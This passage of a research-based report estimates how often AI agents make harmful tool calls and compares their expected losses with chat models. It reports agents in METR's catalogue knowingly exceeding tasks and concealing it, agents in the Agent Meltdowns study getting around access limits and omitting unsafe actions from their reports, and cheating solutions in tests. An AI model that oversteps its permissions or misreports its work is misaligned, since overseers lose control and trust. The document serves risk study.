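The 242 high-autonomy incidents also cover more than erroneous tool calls. They include attacks, such as one that tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and incidents involving systems older than today's language models, such as Tesla's Autopilot in 2016.

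### Why autonomy can look more harmful than it is

Kumar and colleagues' registry shows how easily a pattern in incident data can mislead. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 8% of those involving assistants describe real harm. The figure is 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This looks like strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, but much of the increase comes from how the events became public:

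| How the event became public | Assistants | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 harmful | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 1 of 57 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |

Many of the records for assistants describe flaws that researchers found and disclosed before anyone was harmed, which lowers the assistants' figure. Among failures with no attacker, nearly every record involves real harm, whatever the level of autonomy. Among attacks, the share of records involving real harm still rises somewhat with autonomy, but only three of those records are for assistants, so the increase means little.

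### METR's catalogue of deliberate overreach

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it hid what it had done. In 25 of the cases, the agent did both.

METR's count would not include Lobstar Wilde's transfer, because the agent misunderstood its balance. The count therefore does not measure how often agents make honest mistakes. Better records could have prevented that mistake, but they would not stop an agent that understands a limit and ignores it. Preventing that requires different training or a limit that software enforces. METR also notes that incidents are harder to grade because the public material on them is often very limited.

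The catalogue includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, account for 21 of the 24 public incidents. Anthropic's models appear so often at least partly because it published the cases. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the most interesting incidents. It cannot rule out that companies missed or did not disclose much more severe incidents.

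### Which errors become public

Reporting bias occurs when some kinds of event are more likely than others to be recorded. Wang and colleagues suspect that their record overrepresents severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Failures that a company catches internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear, so small financial errors such as overpaid refunds are probably among the most undercounted.

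A few prolific publishers can also skew a catalogue's figures. One security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Excluding those 75 raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in how serious the problem looks.

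Other catalogues count different things. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in real use. It classifies 25 of the 199 as actions on the wrong target, meaning the wrong environment, file path, recipient or amount. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 547 confirmed failures of coding agents, all from public problem reports on GitHub. It found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks, without deliberate misuse. Developers routinely file public reports and most shoppers don't, so the larger number doesn't show that coding agents fail more often.

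Many records also rely on a single account. Popchanovska and colleagues used one media article for each of their 9,705 incident entries, and several articles may retell the same social media post. Most of what is known about Tassos's wiped drive comes from Tassos, regardless of how many outlets covered it. Kumar and colleagues required a retrievable source and a direct quotation for every record and set aside 52 leads without such a source, but they note that a quotation shows only that someone made the claim.

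Lists of agent disasters are even less reliable when they don't name their sources, because readers can't tell whether an event happened or whether two entries describe the same one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide, cites posts by pseudonymous Reddit users as "corroborating" cases. One post from May 2026 has a title beginning "AI agent wiped Railway DB in 9 seconds". It is almost certainly about the previous month's PocketOS deletion, but someone compiling a list could count it as a second disaster. The guide does link to archived copies of the posts and label them separately from research studies.

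### Tests with a known number of attempts

Tests provide the denominator that incident counts lack, because researchers choose the number of runs and can examine each one. ToolEmu (2024), an early test in which a language model simulated the tools, reported that even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time, and that 68.8% of the failures it identified were realistic risks. These figures are only a historical starting point, because the agents are long out of date and the test deliberately used situations where a mistake could be serious.

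A rate from one test may be of little use for predicting the rate from another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no evidence of agreement.

### Agents that meet an ordinary error

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a website, and introduced ordinary problems like a missing file or a web page that no longer existed. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did at least one thing the researchers rated as moderately or highly unsafe. Agents searched unrelated files, got around access limits or asked strangers for the data. The agents left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports.

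The researchers applied the same method to 406 successful runs without a simulated error and found one moderately unsafe action and no highly unsafe ones, so the errors seem to have triggered the behaviour. In one early trial, an agent that couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website downloaded other files from the researcher's GitHub account, including a safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

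The 64.9% applies only to runs in which an error occurs. If 5% of real jobs had such errors, and agents behaved as they did in the test, about 3.2% of all jobs would involve unsafe behaviour (5% × 64.9%). The study didn't measure how often these errors occur in real jobs. The 64.9% also depends on the mix of errors. With GPT-5, the model the researchers used most, more than half the runs with errors involved a missing web page.

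Much of the behaviour would also have caused no loss of data or money. Some of it was searching unrelated files, which may invade someone's privacy, and some was making false or unsafe statements. Several agents had full access to the test computer, which the researchers consider typical but a careful company would not allow.

### Changes the user did not request

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) measured how often agents try to change an app unrelated to their task. They ran 16 models on 618 tasks across nine simulated apps, for 202,290 runs in total. Each task had an ordinary version and several others that added a complication but kept the same instruction and correct result.

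In the ordinary version of the task, agents tried to change an unrelated app in 0.5% of runs. This rose to 24.5% when they read added text suggesting such a change. The task was otherwise the same, so the added text explains the difference. Both figures include attempts that the app rejected, but not runs in which agents only read an unrelated app.

Another version included a request from someone with no right to change the task. In one example, the user had chosen a new password and a friend emailed to suggest a different one. Agents followed requests of this kind in 43.1% of runs. The friend may not be an attacker, so using the friend's password would be an erroneous tool call.

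The researchers also made some actions return an error that didn't show whether the action had gone through. The agent should check before trying again, but agents handled this badly in up to 49.7% of runs. About 41% of those runs, or roughly a fifth of all runs with such an error, produced a duplicate. In most of the other badly handled runs, the app refused the second attempt.

The 0.5% figure is the closest these tests come to a background rate for unprompted changes, but it covers only changes to the wrong app. It would not count an agent that sends $200 instead of $100 in the right app. The higher figures depend on how often agents come across misleading text. The researchers made this more likely by telling the agent, in most scenarios, to read the user's texts or emails, where they had often planted some. Nobody has measured how common misleading text is in real inboxes.

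### CoworkerBench

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations. Other language models played the agent's colleagues, and 566 checks covered what the agent had to do and what it had to avoid. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, passed every check for the day in 68.2% of single runs. Over three attempts at each day, it passed every check at least once on 84.0% of the days and all three times on 50.0%.

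In one task, the agent acted as a television programming director who had to move a show. In two of three runs, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the email had already reached the advertiser.

A failed day doesn't necessarily mean the agent made an erroneous tool call, because it may have left work undone. The checks on forbidden behaviour are a better guide to erroneous calls, and agents failed about a quarter of them even with more reasoning. Across nine models, more reasoning raised the pass rate on these checks only from 72.1% to 74.9%, compared with a rise from 82.1% to 87.5% for required actions.

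Ordinary offices probably present fewer traps than the test, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one of four models had failed it. Some of the difficulty also affects people. Professionals did about as well as the average agent on checks of discretion and fairness, although they were working at an unfamiliar company with a clock running at eight times normal speed.

The researchers also asked five models to judge whether an agent had handled the day well, without showing them the checks. Four of the five flagged only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. A company that used such a model to review its agent's work would miss most failures and underestimate the agent's error rate.

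### Real usage data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from real use, which provide a large denominator for incident rates. The calls were made by agents that Anthropic's business customers and other developers had built. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

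Anthropic did not count how many of the irreversible calls were mistakes. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 was, the sample would contain about eight irreversible errors. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the sample is a poor guide to shopping or refunds.

Anthropic later counted serious harmful actions in Claude Code, but only in sessions already flagged as suspect, so the rate across all sessions should be much lower.

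*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an error rate. The researchers studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and counted a failure whenever the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The overall failure rate fell over time, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of failures.

A growing share doesn't necessarily mean that broken constraints became more common. Suppose failures fall from 10 to 5 per 100 sessions, while those involving a broken constraint fall from 2 to 1.5. Their share rises from 20% to 30%, although they have become rarer. The method also misses errors the developer didn't notice, and it may count clumsy code that did no harm because the developer objected to it.

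A company could measure its own agent's error rate by checking a random sample of actions against its rules. If an airline checked 300 randomly chosen refunds and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its refunds were wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The checker would need to know the rules and be able to see each customer's booking. The check would miss refunds the agent should have paid but didn't.

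## Do agents cause more damage than chat models?

Even an accurate error rate would not tell the airline what its agent's mistakes cost, or whether a chat model, which can only talk, would have cost less. Many people assume that an agent is the more dangerous of the two, and the reasoning behind this can be set out in five premises:

1. Language models make errors at some rate, whether they talk or act.
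2. A person stands between a chat model's answer and its effect, and catches some of the errors.
3. An agent's action can take effect before anyone looks at it.
4. Some actions are irreversible.
5. Broad access can make a single error very large.

Therefore the same error costs more when the system acts.

Riedl and Desai rely mainly on the second premise when they write that the harms of chat systems are "blunted by the relative passivity of the systems". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, add the third premise when they write that agents' failures can cause greater harm "because humans have fewer chances to intervene". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative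 AI. These are arguments about what can happen, not measurements of losses. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are still limited.

### Calculating the expected loss

Five numbers determine how much a system's errors cost on average:

```
expected loss = actions × error rate × share not caught × cost × share not recovered
```

An error counts as caught if someone stops it before it takes effect. The cost is the average loss from an uncaught error, and the last number is the share of that loss that is never recovered. For a chat model, each answer counts as an action.

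Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests and can have either system handle them. All the figures are invented:

| | Chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share not caught | 20% | 90% |
| Cost per error | $100 | $100 |
| Share not recovered | 100% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $2,000 | $4,500 |

The agent loses more than twice as much as the chat model, even after half of its losses are recovered. The example assumes a higher recovery rate for the agent because a company can look up wrong payments in its records, while a customer who followed bad advice has usually spent the money. The agent does worse only because people catch fewer of its errors, not because its errors are harder to reverse. If it deleted data that had no backup, nothing could be recovered and the loss would be $9,000.

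Changing a single number can reverse the result. If people catch only 10% of the chat model's errors, the same share as for the agent, the chat model's errors cost $9,000, twice as much as the agent's. The losses are equal when people catch 55% of the chat model's errors. Raising the agent's recovery rate from 50% to 80% also reverses the result by cutting its loss to $1,800.

The example assumes that both systems have the same error rate, though an agent's could be higher or lower. An agent often needs several steps to finish a job, and if each of ten steps has an independent 1% chance of error, about 9.6% of jobs contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But an agent can also look up a booking that a chat model would have to guess at, and Bengio and colleagues write that access to tools can make failures less likely.

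The formula can also overstate the loss if people catch large errors more often than small ones. Suppose 90 of the agent's 100 errors cost $10 each and the other ten cost $910 each, so the average is still $100. If people catch all ten large errors and none of the small ones, they have caught 10%, as in the table. But the remaining errors cost $900 in total, and if the company recovers half of that, it loses $450, a tenth of the formula's answer. A company should therefore calculate the loss separately for small and large errors.

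### Do people catch a chat model's errors?

The assumption that people catch 80% of a chat model's errors looks optimistic. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes experiments in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning problems with an intuitive but wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people working alone, participants who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

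According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. If the company's customers did the same, they would catch only 20% of the chat model's errors. The company would then lose $8,000 with the chat model, compared with $4,500 with the agent.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a similar pattern in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, people declined 3% of the time when they could consult the chatbot and 44% when they couldn't. In another, people with the chatbot answered 10% of the questions correctly and had an average confidence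 rating of 76, while those without it answered 28% correctly and had an average rating of 30.

Paying participants 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one helped a little. Those with the chatbot consulted it less often and got 17% right, while people without it got 33% right.

People who ask a company's chatbot about its own policies, as Moffatt did, may have even less reason to check the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often confuse. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Links to sources worked better, probably because they make checking easier, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on wrong answers. Few of the studies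 tested company chatbots directly.

These findings weaken the second premise but don't refute it. The film questions were hard to judge by common sense, and a mistake cost at most 10 cents. People presumably take more care before spending hundreds of dollars on a flight. Shaw and Nave's participants were also far more likely to reject wrong answers when they had incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback. Users at least have time to check a chat answer before acting on it, while the PocketOS deletion left no time for checking.

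People are no more attentive when an agent asks for approval than when a chat model gives them an answer. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If people catch roughly the same share of errors from agents and chat models, which of the two does more damage depends mainly on how much harm each error causes and how much of that harm can be undone.

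### Lasting harm and broad access

A false statement can be hard to correct too. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot falsely portrayed a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes the journalist had reported on. Microsoft removed the false claims, but they reappeared after three days. Microsoft could in principle have kept working on the problem until the claims stopped appearing, whereas deleted data can't be restored if no copy exists. Some actions are clearly irreversible, which is all the fourth premise requires.

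An agent's mistakes with cryptocurrency can be hard to undo. Marino and Juels note, however, that the issuers of some stablecoins, which are tokens usually tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze or confiscate funds. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, are harder to fix because even their creators usually can't change or delete them. If an agent published a faulty contract, the contract could keep losing people's money after the owner shut the agent down.

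A person who follows a chat model's advice acts with all of their own permissions, so an engineer who pastes a bad command into a live database can do as much damage as an agent with the same login. Skilled readers also miss errors. Wang and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte produced with AI for an Australian government department at a cost of A$440,000. It contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an outside academic found only after publication.

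An agent adds the ability to use its access many times before anyone notices a problem. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent from Lovable, a company that builds apps with AI, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

The company that deploys an agent can limit the agent's access, for instance by giving it a key that permits only small refunds, but it can't control what a customer does with a chatbot's advice in this way. The fifth premise is therefore true of many agents, but mostly because of choices their deployers made.

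### Deaths linked to chatbots

The gravest known harms from language models involve conversation. Wang and colleagues cite the death by suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI companion chatbot over about ten months. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot fuelled the attachment. A Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks in which he became emotionally dependent on a chatbot that reinforced his anxiety about the climate. In a third case, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet, and he died while trying to get there.

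None of these chatbots needed a tool to contribute to the harm. Wang and colleagues write that repeated conversation is enough to produce emotional dependency. In the best-documented cases of erroneous tool calls, people lost money, data or service, and no one is known to have died as a result.

These cases are a strong objection to the claim that agents do more damage overall, because a few deaths can outweigh a great many bad refunds. If one uncaught chat error in 100,000 contributed to a death, and a regulator valued preventing a death at $10 million, such deaths alone would add $100 to the average cost of an uncaught chat error, doubling the figure in the table. The cases do not contradict the argument's narrower conclusion, which compares the same error in two systems. The harm done by companion chatbots does not change how much a wrong refund rule costs when a chatbot states it or when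 an agent applies it.

The deaths are weak evidence of how dangerous a single conversation is, because chat models have so many users. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week as of early 2026. It is also hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to a suicide. A chat model that is given tools can still hold conversations, so an agent that people also confide in could cause both kinds of harm.

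### Knight Capital and ordinary software

Ordinary software has caused far larger losses than any known tool-call error. On August 1, 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. That is about a thousand times Pash's $450,000 valuation of Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, describes what happened.

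Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked the work.

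Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg. Seven years later, when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept trading without a limit.

While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy later. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

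Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but staff generally did not read such messages. After trading began, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this made the problem worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

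The Knight Capital case shows that software can do enormous damage without a language model. Amazon argued similarly that any developer tool could have caused the Kiro outage. But Knight's router acted on its own, so the case supports the claim that acting is more dangerous than advising. If the router had only recommended trades, a trader entering one every ten seconds could have made 270 in 45 minutes. Making the router's 4 million trades would have taken almost 15,000 traders, and some of them would surely have questioned the trades.

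The SEC also linked speed to damage, writing that automated trading without proper controls "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions first built up, but no software stopped the router when the account exceeded it.

A successful test is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for ordinary software, because an agent can choose an action that nobody wrote or expected, and may choose differently the next time. Knight's program followed instructions that someone had written, and a test of the old function could have revealed the fault. A limit enforced by separate software works for both agents and ordinary programs.

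Companies have used trading programs with access to billions of dollars for decades, and Knight is one of the worst cases. Few agents have had comparable access, so the size of Knight's loss does not show that ordinary software is more dangerous than agents.

### Better models with more access

As models improve, they should make fewer errors per task, but companies may give them more to do. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that companies have deployed them much more widely as a result. In the example, suppose the agent's error rate halves to 0.5% and the company gives it 50,000 requests instead of 10,000. The total loss rises from $4,500 to $11,250, although the loss per request falls from 45 cents to 22.5 cents.

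People seem to give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience with it and as it improves. Anthropic found that newer users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of times a person intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

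Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they were not necessarily becoming careless. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which can work well if mistakes develop slowly enough.

A higher total loss may be acceptable to a company if it gets enough in return. An agent that handles five times as many requests at half the loss per request causes 2.5 times the total loss, but it may still be a good investment. However, a customer who loses a booking to one of the extra errors doesn't benefit from the lower average loss. Broader access also makes each error more damaging, which could cancel the reduction in loss per request. If the error rate halves but the agent can now issue refunds four times as large, the expected loss per request doubles.

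### Errors that agents prevent

Incident records include an agent's wrong refund but not the wrong refund an employee might have made in its place. If employees handled the same 10,000 requests with a 2% error rate, and the other numbers were the same as for the agent, their errors would cost $9,000. Switching to the agent would then save $4,500 despite its errors.

A person who acts on a chat model's answer can also introduce new errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual resources. In the example, the chat model gives 9,900 correct answers. If customers misread or misapplied 1% of them, the 99 new errors would cost $9,900 at $100 each, assuming nobody recovered anything. The chat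 model's total would rise from $2,000 to $11,900, far more than the agent's.

This is the most serious objection to the argument, because the second premise covers only the errors that people catch and leaves out the ones they add. But the objection does not show that agents are safer. To know whether an agent saves money, a company has to measure how often its employees make mistakes on the same requests, and public records contain almost no such comparisons.

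An agent's errors may also be more uniform than those of human employees. If one of 20 employees misremembers the refund rule, about 5% of customers get the wrong amount. If a single agent handles all the requests and has the rule wrong, every customer who asks for that refund may get the wrong amount.

Expected loss doesn't show this difference because it is an average. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $45 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $4,500. Most companies could absorb a $4,500 loss many times, but a $45 million loss could put them out of business. An agent can therefore make fewer mistakes than the employees it replaces and still expose the company to a loss that no single employee could have caused.
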